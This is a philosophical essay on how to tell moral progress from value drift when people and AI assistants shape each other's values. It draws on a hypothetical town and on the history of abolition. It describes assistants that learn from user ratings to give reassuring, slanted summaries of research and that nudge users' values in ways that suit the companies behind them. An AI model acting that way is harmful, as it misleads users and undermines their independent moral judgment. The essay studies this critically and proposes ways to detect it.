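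If he grew up in Alder, though, he may think she looks peaceful. AI can affect even quick judgments about what people see, although an assistant can't make a red book look blue. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, people who had seen a biased network's answers later judged more sets of faces to be sad, before seeing its next answer. Moral reactions take years to form, so the feedback loop has much longer to affect them.

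Beisbart and Brun, like C. I. Lewis, think that some of the judgments in an equilibrium must have credibility of their own. They leave it to theories of memory, testimony, intuition and so on to determine which ones. They also think that a normal person can tell reasonably well which of her judgments deserve trust, and they note that anyone who is not a sceptic about justification has to assume this. That assumption is reasonable in general, but it is in doubt in Alder, where people may have learned from their assistants which of their feelings to trust.

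Facts look more promising. Brun, Betz and Beisbart describe an example from the philosopher Manuel Cordes, in which a principle in British law barred courts from re-examining a case. When DNA testing arrived, the principle clashed with people's convictions about what ought to happen, and lawmakers abandoned it. Nobody's moral views affect the result of a DNA test. Death rates might provide a similar test in Alder. If old people who had only a companion died much sooner than those with human visitors, Alder's people would have to explain this, whatever they thought about dignity.

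Such facts help only if people have reasons to believe them that do not depend on the moral view in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that nobody should be very badly off. She supports this with two theories: that nobody should be badly off except through their own choice, and that nobody is responsible for their choices. If she believes the second theory only because she is sure that nobody should be very badly off, the two theories give that belief no further support. DePaul thought a rule against this was unnecessary, since anyone who invented background beliefs to fit her moral view would not be following the method. But in Alder it could happen without anyone inventing beliefs on purpose. People rate reassuring answers more highly, so assistants learn to summarise research on loneliness in a reassuring way. People then cite the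 research as independent support for their view that visits are optional.

In the equations of Tomašev and colleagues, when a user observes fixed conditions directly, her distance from the values that fit them halves about every 31 steps at the default rates. If half of what she learns about her conditions is really the assistant's own view, halving takes about 66 steps, and if nine tenths is, it takes about 343. Her values still get close to the ones that fit eventually, but a society might not have that long.

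Where the input really is independent, this test is better than the earlier ones. It catches drift that depends on a factual mistake and accepts progress that comes from correcting one. But it also accepts drift that involves no factual mistake. For example, Alder and Birch could agree on every death rate and measure of loneliness and still disagree about dignity.

### Agreement between societies

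If Alder's people distrust their own input, they could compare their conclusions with those of other societies that have their own assistants. Like the agreement of witnesses, this is good evidence if each society is somewhat reliable and none copies another. A standard statistical formula shows how quickly shared influences reduce its value. If the errors of any two societies have a correlation of *r*, the average opinion of *n* societies is only as accurate as the average of

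*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Twenty societies are equivalent to about seven independent ones if *r* is 0.1, and to fewer than two if *r* is 0.5. With *r* at 0.5, even a thousand societies would be equivalent to only about two.

The correlation *r* is between the societies' errors, not their views. Societies may agree because they are all right, in which case they share no error, or because they have made the same mistake, and their agreement alone doesn't show which. To estimate *r*, researchers would have to find out what the societies share, including the companies that supply their assistants, the text the models were trained on, and the news and films people see.

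Contact alone can produce agreement. Suppose one society's conditions favour 0 on the visiting scale and another's favour 1. Without contact, each settles at the value its own conditions favour. In the equations of Tomašev and colleagues, the two settle at 0.33 and 0.67 if people learn from the other society as fast as from their own conditions, and at 0.48 and 0.52 if they learn from it ten times as fast. In the second case, an observer would find the two nearly agreeing on a value that neither society's conditions favour. Tomašev and colleagues call this *normative mode collapse*.

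Baumgaertner and Lassiter point out that two people may reach the same equilibrium because they happened to resolve conflicts between principle and intuition in similar ways, not because of anything in the subject itself. This can happen even if the two people have never met. Similarly, two companies that train their models by the same method might produce this kind of agreement without sharing any data.

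People who agree for different reasons may still have got those reasons from one source. Rawls hoped that Kantians, utilitarians and religious believers could all support the same liberal principles, each from within their own outlook. If believers and utilitarians in Alder had each worked out for themselves that visits are optional, that would be better evidence than everyone repeating the same theory of dignity. But an assistant can offer the believers a religious argument for that conclusion and the utilitarians an argument about well-being.

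Checking for agreement would expose drift much better if the sources were separate. It would still not protect moral progress, because the first society to make a moral discovery will disagree with all the others.

### Taking the AI away

One way to test whether Alder's values depend on AI is to switch the AI off and see whether people keep their values. Tomašev and colleagues do not propose this test, but their equations imply that people at an equilibrium would keep their values however strongly the AI influenced them. At each step in their model, the assistant's picture of the user, *M*, moves towards her actual values, *V*, and it stops only when the two are equal. As they note, the AI's pull on her, α(*M* − *V*), therefore vanishes at an equilibrium. This is true however strong the AI's influence, α, is. Taking the AI away sets α to zero, but the pull is already zero, so the user stays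 where she is.

The table gives four examples, all with the default rates. In each, the assistant began at 1 and the user at 0.

| Situation when the AI goes | User's position then | Where she ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Settled, having learned only from the assistant | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Settled, with conditions that followed her | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Not yet settled (ten steps in), conditions fixed at 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
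| Settled, conditions fixed at 0, but a company's training keeps pulling the assistant towards 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

In the first two examples the assistant moved the user a long way, but removing it does not reveal this. In the other two she moves because the assistant was still pulling her when it was removed. So withdrawal can detect a pull that is still going on, but not one that has already had its full effect. Persistence is therefore no sign that people reached their values soundly. People keep believing what a good teacher taught them after they leave school, but cult members may also keep believing what their leader taught them after the leader dies.

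A change in people's values after AI assistants are withdrawn doesn't prove that the earlier values were bad, either. If conditions in a society rewarded cruelty and its assistants were holding people to older, kinder values, removing the assistants would make people crueller.

A real withdrawal would also be harder to interpret than the one in the model. If Alder switched off its companions, thousands of old people would have nobody to talk to, and many relatives would start visiting. Their visits might show that the relatives had believed in the duty all along, or equally that they think people should visit when there is no companion, which Alder's theory already implies.

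### Disturbing the equilibrium

A disturbance can reveal more than a withdrawal. The results below again come from the model and are not in the paper. Suppose a user and her assistant have settled, and then an event such as a friend's death moves her 0.3 along the scale. The two will return to their old position if fixed conditions anchor her values, and settle at a new one if nothing does. The second column of the table shows how far they end up from their old position, and the third shows the same for a disturbance that also moves the assistant by 0.3.

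| What the user learns from | Final shift if only she moves | Final shift if both move |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions that stay fixed, α = 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditions that follow her, α = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Nothing but the assistant, α = 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Nothing but the assistant, α = 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

In the last row, a user with a very influential assistant moves four fifths of the way back to her earlier values, although nothing outside the pair anchors them. The assistant still has its old picture of her and draws her back towards it. Researchers who disturbed only people's values could easily mistake this for an anchor outside the pair. To avoid the mistake, they would have to change the assistant's picture of those values at the same time.

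These tests would also need to run for a long time. Even with fixed conditions, the return is slow, especially if the assistant has a strong influence. If researchers stopped after ten steps, they would find an anchored pair still far from its old position and might conclude that it had settled at the new one.

In the model, this test separates anchored values from unanchored ones. That is more than any of the other tests can do with a settled equilibrium, but it does not separate progress from drift. People may be drawn back by a shortage of carers rather than by anything they owe their grandmothers. A return may also show only *local* stability. A ball at the bottom of a valley rolls back after a small push, and it would do the same in the next valley. Alder and Birch might each recover from a small disturbance because each has a theory that can absorb it, while a larger one could send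 either society into the other's position. The model cannot represent this because it has only one equilibrium when conditions are fixed.

Failing to return to the earlier equilibrium isn't always a bad sign. Suppose the companions stop working for a month and grandchildren fill in. Once the companions are working again, some of the grandchildren keep visiting because they have found out how much their visits mean to the old people. The grandchildren's values have settled somewhere new because they learned something.

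Researchers can't move a whole society 0.3 along a moral scale, so they would have to wait for natural shocks, such as an epidemic that closes care homes or the collapse of a company that makes AI companions. Most of these change people's conditions, as the shocks simulated by Tomašev and colleagues do. If the change is permanent, an anchored pair will also move, because its anchor has moved. If a pair learns nothing from conditions, the shock won't disturb it, so it will look stable.

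A temporary shock would be more informative, because once care homes reopen and staffing is back to normal, researchers could see whether people's views return to what they were. But an epidemic that killed many residents would leave families with new memories and governments with new rules, so conditions might never be quite the same. And if it struck every town at once, there would be no unaffected town to compare them with.

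### Groups without AI and judgments from before it

Researchers can run experiments on small groups that nobody could run on a whole society. For example, they could recruit 600 people, form 60 groups of ten, and randomly choose half of the groups to be allowed an AI assistant while they discuss a set of moral questions for several weeks. Every group would get the same human-written briefing. The researchers would then compare the range of views in the two halves as well as the averages.

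Researchers should randomly assign whole groups rather than individuals, because members of a group influence each other. The formula for societies applies here too. If the final views of two members of the same group have a correlation of 0.2, the 600 people provide about as much information as 214 independent people. Doubling either the number of groups or the size of each group would require 1,200 people, but having more groups would raise this figure to about 429, while having larger groups would raise it only to 250.

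Work on reflective equilibrium suggests further precautions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers doubt that members of the public have moral theories to report, and prefer to ask for their judgments about particular cases. The encyclopedia also describes a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Each group should therefore get the cases in its own random order, since groups given the same order might agree because of it.

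Participants would still arrive with views they had formed in a world full of AI. A group without an assistant shows what AI adds to a few weeks of discussion, not what people would think if AI had never existed. Researchers could record how much each person had used assistants before and check whether light users reached different conclusions, although light users probably differ from heavy users in other ways.

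Judgments that people made before AI was common do not have this problem. Court rulings, the minutes of hospital ethics committees, letters to advice columnists and old surveys record what people thought, and often why. Researchers could put the same cases to people today. They would also need to know how opinion was already changing. Suppose the share of people who thought visits were optional rose from 20 to 30 per cent in the decade before assistants arrived and from 30 to 60 per cent in the decade after. If the earlier trend had continued, the share would have reached 40 per cent, so only 20 of the 30 points need a new explanation. AI may not explain all of those 20 points, since other things will have changed too.

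An archive can't show that the older judgments were better, and using it to condemn every later change would repeat the mistake of judging Alder by its grandparents. It is most useful as a source the loop cannot revise, if people read the documents themselves. If an assistant chooses which letters to show them and summarises the rest, the archive becomes one more thing people learn about through the assistant.

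Transcripts of the group discussions would also show what someone had just heard when she changed her mind, and people who write to advice columnists often explain what troubled them. Nobody could infer either of these from the values people finally settled on.

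## Tests that look at how the equilibrium was reached

Two towns could both stop believing in a duty to visit elderly relatives, but for different reasons. In one, people gave up the duty after hundreds of old people told them that they dreaded visits from resentful relatives. In the other, people gave it up because their AI assistants kept telling them not to feel guilty. The two towns' values could be equally coherent and stable, yet most people would trust the first town's conclusion more. Philosophers have proposed several conditions that might explain why.

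Britain's abolition of slavery is again a useful check on them, since historians know a good deal about how it happened.

### How Britain turned against slavery

John Newton, who later wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships in the 1750s. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts that he was deeply religious and had no scruples about the trade. He looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists began to challenge it.

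In the Sentience Institute's history of the campaign, early steps include a 1772 court case that freed a man whose owner was about to ship him to Jamaica, and the founding of an abolition committee in 1787. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes the many pamphlets, sermons and pictures that followed, the petitions to Parliament from all over the country, and a boycott of sugar grown by slaves. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833. HistPhil credits both campaigners in Britain and the resistance of enslaved people overseas.

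Some of the most important evidence came from people who had lived in slavery. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his freedom, published his autobiography in 1789 and toured Britain with it. Mary Prince, who grew up in slavery in Bermuda, published a book in 1831 that described the floggings she suffered. These accounts made it harder for slavery's defenders to keep claiming that slaves were well treated and content. The claim became even harder to maintain at the end of 1831, when tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica rebelled.

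Chance also played a part. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown says the abolition movement began when it did because the American Revolution and its aftermath changed the political and moral climate. Brown also told 80,000 Hours that abolition was not inevitable. Many civilisations kept slaves, but a lasting campaign to ban slavery began only once. So a society can improve its values after an accidental start, and the 52 raters in Alder who happened to like reassurance don't by themselves discredit Alder's values.

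### Explaining the old view's mistakes

MacIntyre (1977), in *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative, and the Philosophy of Science*, discusses people who find that they have badly misunderstood their own lives. For example, a man thinks his colleagues value him, and then his employer suddenly fires him. MacIntyre thinks the man needs a new account of his past that explains both why his old belief made sense and how it misled him. Similarly, he thinks a scientific theory is better than its predecessor if people can tell a true history in which the newer theory explains where the older one went wrong.

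The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued that people can rank two moral views without a neutral standard if they can show that moving from one to the other corrects a mistake. For example, someone who thinks she sees an elephant in a classroom will rub her eyes and look again. She trusts the second look because it removes a common source of error. Taylor also thought that opponents in a moral argument usually share enough values for one to show the other what he has been confused about or unwilling to face.

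Abolition meets this condition well. Most of slavery's defenders already disapproved of cruelty, so abolitionists could appeal to that. In 1788 Newton blamed inattention and self-interest for the nation's earlier failure to see the wrong. Any slave captain could have understood that explanation.

Alder seems to meet it too. Its people say their grandparents needed a sense of duty because they had no machines to do the work. But a grandmother could explain Alder's new view just as easily, by saying that visiting was a nuisance and the firms sold people an excuse. Each account presents the other side's belief as understandable but mistaken, and an assistant could write either in a few seconds.

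Requiring the history to be true might separate them. If Alder's explanation is right, people who had plenty of help should have felt less of a duty even before there were companions. Historians could check this by looking at wealthy families with servants. If these families believed as strongly as poor families did that relatives owed visits, that would be evidence against Alder's explanation. This test goes beyond coherence, since a coherent history can be false. But it only tests an explanation of why people believed in the duty, and they may have been right even if they believed in it for bad reasons.

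### Approval along the way

Another idea is that a change in values is sound if the people who held the old values would have approved of it. Their approval depends on how much of the change they consider at once.

Suppose that everyone accepts any view within 0.05 of their own on the visiting scale, and that Alder's view moves by 0.03 a year in the same direction. Each year's people will accept the next year's view. But after two years the view has moved by 0.06, which the people of the first year would reject, and after 30 years it has moved by 0.90, which would appall them.

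Alder could require approval from people further back. The table shows how long it would take to move from one end of the scale to the other if people always accept a difference of up to 0.05.

| Whose approval Alder needs | Fastest steady change per year | Time to cross the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's people | 0.05 | 20 years |
| The people of 10 years ago | 0.005 | 200 years |
| The people of 30 years ago | 0.0017 | 600 years |
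| The first year's people | None beyond 0.05 in total | Never |

This condition therefore limits how fast values can change, which slows progress as much as drift. Britain took 46 years to get from the first abolition committee to the end of slavery. If that counts as crossing the scale, only the weakest rule in the table would have allowed a change that fast.

A better version would be to tell the earlier people what changed their successors' minds and then ask their opinion. The young Newton might have been moved by Equiano's book. But this is MacIntyre's condition again, and it is harder to apply here because the earlier people are usually dead, so somebody has to guess what they would have thought.

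### Acceptance that power produces

The British philosopher Bernard Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, defends what he calls the *critical theory principle*. People's acceptance of a justification for a coercive power does not count if that same power produced the acceptance. For example, one slave might say he is content because he expects a flogging for complaining, and another might sincerely believe he is content because his masters have taught him to since childhood. Neither man's acceptance helps justify his masters' power.

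In *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, Aytac (2022) interprets the principle as a rule against circular reasoning. On this reading, people reason in a circle when they trust their rulers because of what the rulers' schools taught them and have no independent way to check whether the teachers were reliable.

The principle applies to AI developers. Alder's theory of dignity suits the firms that make the companions. According to the theory, an old woman with a companion depends on nobody's goodwill, but she actually depends on a company that can raise the price, change the software or stop doing repairs. Alder's people overlook this partly because they discuss dignity with assistants that the same companies trained, so their acceptance of the theory doesn't help justify the companies' position. Birch's people believe that machines should not replace visitors, which must cost the firms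 sales. The firms' training influenced this belief too, but it would be odd to call it self-justification, so Birch does somewhat better on this condition.

Aytac's argument shows that the principle also applies to cases without domination, which helps answer a developer who could reply that nobody forces people to use an assistant. For example, citizens may accept a government's claims because they identify with it, and they may identify with it because of how it treats other people. Aytac counts this breadth against Williams, who wanted a theory of the state that separates legitimate rule from domination. For judging the history of a value, the breadth seems an advantage, since a person can reason in a circle without being coerced.

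The more serious difficulty, which Williams admits, is deciding when power has "produced" a belief. In an earlier book, which Aytac quotes, Williams wrote of power as the "sole reason" for accepting a claim. That standard would clear almost every developer, because Alder's people also have friends and memories of their own. But if any contribution from power were enough, the principle would also discount what children learn in state schools about the evils of slavery. It may be more useful to find out whether people can check what an assistant tells them against sources that its developer does not control.

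Even where the principle applies, it only removes a piece of evidence. According to HistPhil, the British Navy spent decades after 1807 suppressing the slave trade. Abolition was right even if some countries accepted it because of British warships, though in that case their acceptance was poor evidence that it was right.

### Would people have believed it anyway?

*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad 2024) uses an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. A person believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learns that somebody gave her a pill designed to make her believe it. She has lost her reason for holding the belief, because she would have believed it whether or not it was true. She hasn't learned that it is false, and one species does grow wild there.

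In 2006 Sharon Street made a similar argument about values in general. Natural selection shaped what people care about, and she saw no reason to think that knowing independent moral truths would have helped anyone have more children. So it would be a remarkable coincidence if people's values matched such truths. Even if this argument is sound, it can't help to choose between Alder and Birch, or between either of them and a society without AI, because evolution shaped the values of all three. To help with that choice, a debunking argument has to identify something that affected one history and not the other.

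The loop provides a candidate. A grandson who is told he needn't visit his grandmother rates the answer highly because it is pleasant to hear, and he would have enjoyed it just as much if he did owe her a visit. Ratings like his therefore carry no information about whether the duty exists, so an assistant that learned from them has learned nothing about it.

But a careless version of this argument would also debunk the abolitionist view that slavery was wrong. Americans would have rebelled against Britain whether or not slavery was wrong, and without their rebellion the British might not have turned against slavery when they did. To avoid this, the argument has to distinguish what prompted people to think about slavery from their reasons for concluding that it was wrong.

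The politics of the 1780s led people to look at slavery. They then found evidence, such as the floggings and the deaths on the ships, that they would not have found if slavery had been harmless.

In Alder, the shortage of carers made people reconsider visiting, and nothing is wrong with that. It matters more whether their conclusion depended on how old people fared. Researchers could compare towns where the companions worked well with towns where they left old people miserable. If opinion changed just as much in both, it did not depend on how old people fared.

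This is one of the better tests, but it relies on the moral judgment that misery counts against an arrangement. Alder and Birch share that judgment, so they could both accept the result. The result would still not settle their dispute about dignity, and neither would a comparison of death rates.

### The people who bear the costs

Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, argues that people can improve their moral principles by trying them out. They are more likely to correct their biases if everyone affected helps to design these experiments and interpret the results. After abolition, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all had to work out what free labour meant. Former owners often thought it meant working for wages on the same plantation, while many freed people wanted land and control of their own time. Anderson holds that the freed people's resistance was critical in shaping how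 everyone came to understand freedom.

The reason for this condition is that people burdened by an arrangement know things that others don't, and have no motive to overlook them. Coherence doesn't prevent others from overlooking these things, since slaveholders could have made their beliefs as coherent as they liked without consulting a single slave.

Collecting everybody's ratings is a poor substitute for this kind of inclusion. Suppose Alder had 1,000 early raters, 50 of them old people living alone. If 10 of those 50 preferred the reassuring answer and 510 of the other 950 did too, the total in favour would be 520. That matches Alder's 52 per cent, even though four in five of the people waiting for visits disliked the answer.

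Alder's people would say that they stopped condemning something harmless. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell count this as a real form of moral progress, as when people stopped thinking it a sin to lend money at interest. A grandmother should know more than her grandson about whether staying away from her is harmless, so the obvious check is to ask her. She has to be asked early, because after ten years with a companion she may say what the companion has taught her to say.

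Inclusion also doesn't settle how much each person's losses should count. The daughters who used to do the visiting are also affected, and they may want the opposite of what their mothers want. It matters a great deal who weighs these losses. Slaveholders had a stake in abolition too, and Parliament paid them £20 million in compensation but paid nothing to the people they had enslaved.

### Keeping other ways of living

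In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people are entitled to rely on an opinion only if others are free to contradict it. He also wanted people to try different ways of living, so that everyone could see how each turned out. By this standard, a change in values deserves more trust if other views survive and the society could still reverse it.

The change in Alder might be difficult to reverse. Thirty years on, the carers have found other jobs, no bus goes to the care home on Sundays, and hardly anyone under forty has sat through a dull afternoon with an old person out of duty. If the fall in diversity among GPT-4 users continued, it would be worrying for the same reason.

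Abolition poses a problem for this condition because it deliberately and permanently ended a way of living. Mill would answer that people are free to experiment only as long as they don't harm others. This is a good answer about slavery, but Alder and Birch disagree about whether leaving an old woman with a machine harms her.

It seems better to protect the people who argue for a practice than the practice itself. Slavery's defenders could still publish after 1833, and abolition survived their arguments. Alder can claim something similar, since nobody bans Birch's arguments and assistants explain them to anyone who asks. But Alder lacks people who have lived by Birch's view and can describe it from experience.

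Even a society with plenty of such people may choose badly. Variety makes it easier to find and correct a mistake, but it isn't evidence that the current view is correct.

### Ammann's account of legitimate change

Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, has applied some of these ideas to AI. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann judges legitimacy by how a change comes about, and illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and spends weeks going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley watches one jazz video after another because a recommendation system keeps suggesting them.

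Daniel's change is legitimate because he directed it and could have stopped at any point, whereas Elsa could neither direct nor stop hers. Finley is somewhere in between. All three might end up with equally coherent tastes, so this condition can distinguish cases that a test of coherence alone cannot.

Most people in Alder resemble Finley. They asked what to do on Sunday, without asking anyone to change their idea of duty, and they could have stopped using their assistants but mostly didn't. However, Ammann's conditions concern a person whose values change. A girl who grows up in Alder never believed in the duty to visit, so there was no process of change for her to direct or stop.

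The conditions could instead apply to a whole society, requiring that its people knew their values were changing and could have acted together to slow or reverse the change. Abolition does well on this test, since Parliament and the public argued about it openly for decades. Alder does badly, because nobody there decided to abandon the duty to visit. But much moral change happens gradually without anyone deciding on it, and some of that is surely progress. Ammann accepts a drawback of this kind, conceding that the account would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could back out.

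### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose mathematical limits on how an AI system may change the person who uses it. The system would try to improve her life, subject to five constraints:

- *Inner coherence*: conflict among her wants, goals, identity and values stays below a set total.
- *Reflective endorsement*: looking back from the end of the period, she does not regret what happened by more than a set amount.
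- *Bounded influence*: her preferences stay close to where they would have gone under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor.
- *Epistemic integrity*: the system does not make her factual beliefs less accurate, on average, where those beliefs affect her preferences.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

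Alder would easily satisfy the constraint on reflective endorsement, because Kanwal and Tran measure regret by the preferences a person ends up with. They mention that one could instead require endorsement over a longer window, but that would bring back the speed limit.

Requiring inner coherence does not rule out Alder either, and it might have hindered abolition. A woman in 1790 might have enjoyed sugar and hated cruelty. If an assistant had told her how slaves grew the sugar, her tastes would have conflicted with her conscience, perhaps for years. The constraint would have counted against telling her unless it permitted a large total amount of conflict.

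Bounded influence is a stronger test. Kanwal and Tran describe part of it as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula is stricter. The distance between a person's expected preferences with the AI and her expected preferences under the baseline must never exceed a fixed maximum. If the maximum is 0.05, an assistant that moves her away from the baseline by 0.03 a year breaks the rule in the second year. The rule would therefore catch slow drift like Alder's, provided that somebody could estimate the baseline.

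Another part of the constraint adds up these distances over time and caps the total. Staying 0.1 from the baseline for 30 years adds as much to the total as staying 0.6 away for five. A lasting change therefore adds more than a temporary one of the same size, which helps limit bad changes but also restricts good ones. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences involve serious harm, such as discrimination or violence. In a slave society, it would protect slaveholders from being persuaded to give up slavery.

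The epistemic integrity constraint would have helped in Alder. An assistant would violate it by making the research on loneliness sound more reassuring than it was, however much users liked the summary. But the constraint covers only factual errors. Kanwal and Tran explicitly exclude moral disagreement, so it doesn't address the dispute about dignity.

Empowerment protects a user less as her values become harder to change. At the start of the loop, the assistant is unsure what she wants and should keep her options open. As the two converge, its picture of her becomes more accurate and her preferences become more stable, so the constraint loosens. It would be better to strengthen this protection as the AI's influence on her grows. Kanwal and Tran make a similar argument, that systems with more influence should face stricter requirements.

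They don't claim that their five constraints are the only correct ones. They also say that once preferences can change, people must decide which changes count as improvements before deciding what an aligned system should do. The constraints that restrain the loop most compare it with something outside it, either the evidence or a baseline. Those that test only whether a person is consistent and satisfied add little to the requirement of coherence.

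### Who judges the history?

The loop may also change how people judge a history. Alder's people might come to think that a woman directs her own life if she picked her own assistant, or that a society includes everyone if it collects everyone's ratings. By those standards, Alder's history would look excellent.

Dale and Saad describe a similar regress in AI alignment. Suppose people conclude that all their values are unreliable and decide to build an AI that follows the true moral theory, whatever that is. They still have to judge that this is the right instruction to give, and that judgment is as suspect as the rest. They can't escape the regress if they doubt every value at once. The doubts about Alder are more limited, so a practical answer is possible.

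The best answer is to fix the conditions in advance and have people with different stakes check them. Medical researchers register what they will measure before a trial starts, so that they can't search the results afterwards for something that improved. Suppose, for example, that 80 per cent of cases of progress and 40 per cent of cases of drift meet each of the six historical conditions, and that the conditions' errors are independent. If a society can choose afterwards which condition to cite, 95 per cent of cases of drift will meet at least one. If it commits beforehand to requiring at least four, 18 per cent of cases of drift will pass, along with 90 per cent of cases of progress.

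The conditions are harder to reinterpret later if the groups judging them have different stakes. A company that sells companions would like a customer survey to count as "inclusion". A union of care workers would object, and so might an association of daughters, for different reasons. If all three agree that Alder met a condition, it probably did.

Dale and Saad propose a version of this, a parliament of AIs with different outlooks that can act only when most or all of them agree. An argument that misleads one member may not mislead the others, and the parliament's mistakes will mostly be failures to act, which people can correct. But their illustration uses three copies of GPT-4, trained to argue like a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common sense, and copies of one model are likely to share some blind spots. Failing to act also won't stop values from drifting if they already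 are.

Human judges have the same weakness if the company, the union and the daughters all consult similar assistants, because they will have the same information despite their different interests. The six conditions would then tend to fail together, so they wouldn't be independent checks.

Fixing conditions early also preserves the blind spots of whoever wrote them. Planters writing such a list in Jamaica in 1750 would hardly have included the testimony of slaves, which the island's courts refused to hear against white people. A society could allow amendments that take effect only after a long delay, to stop people from rewriting the standards for judging their own decade. But the same delay would have applied to an amendment admitting testimony like Equiano's.
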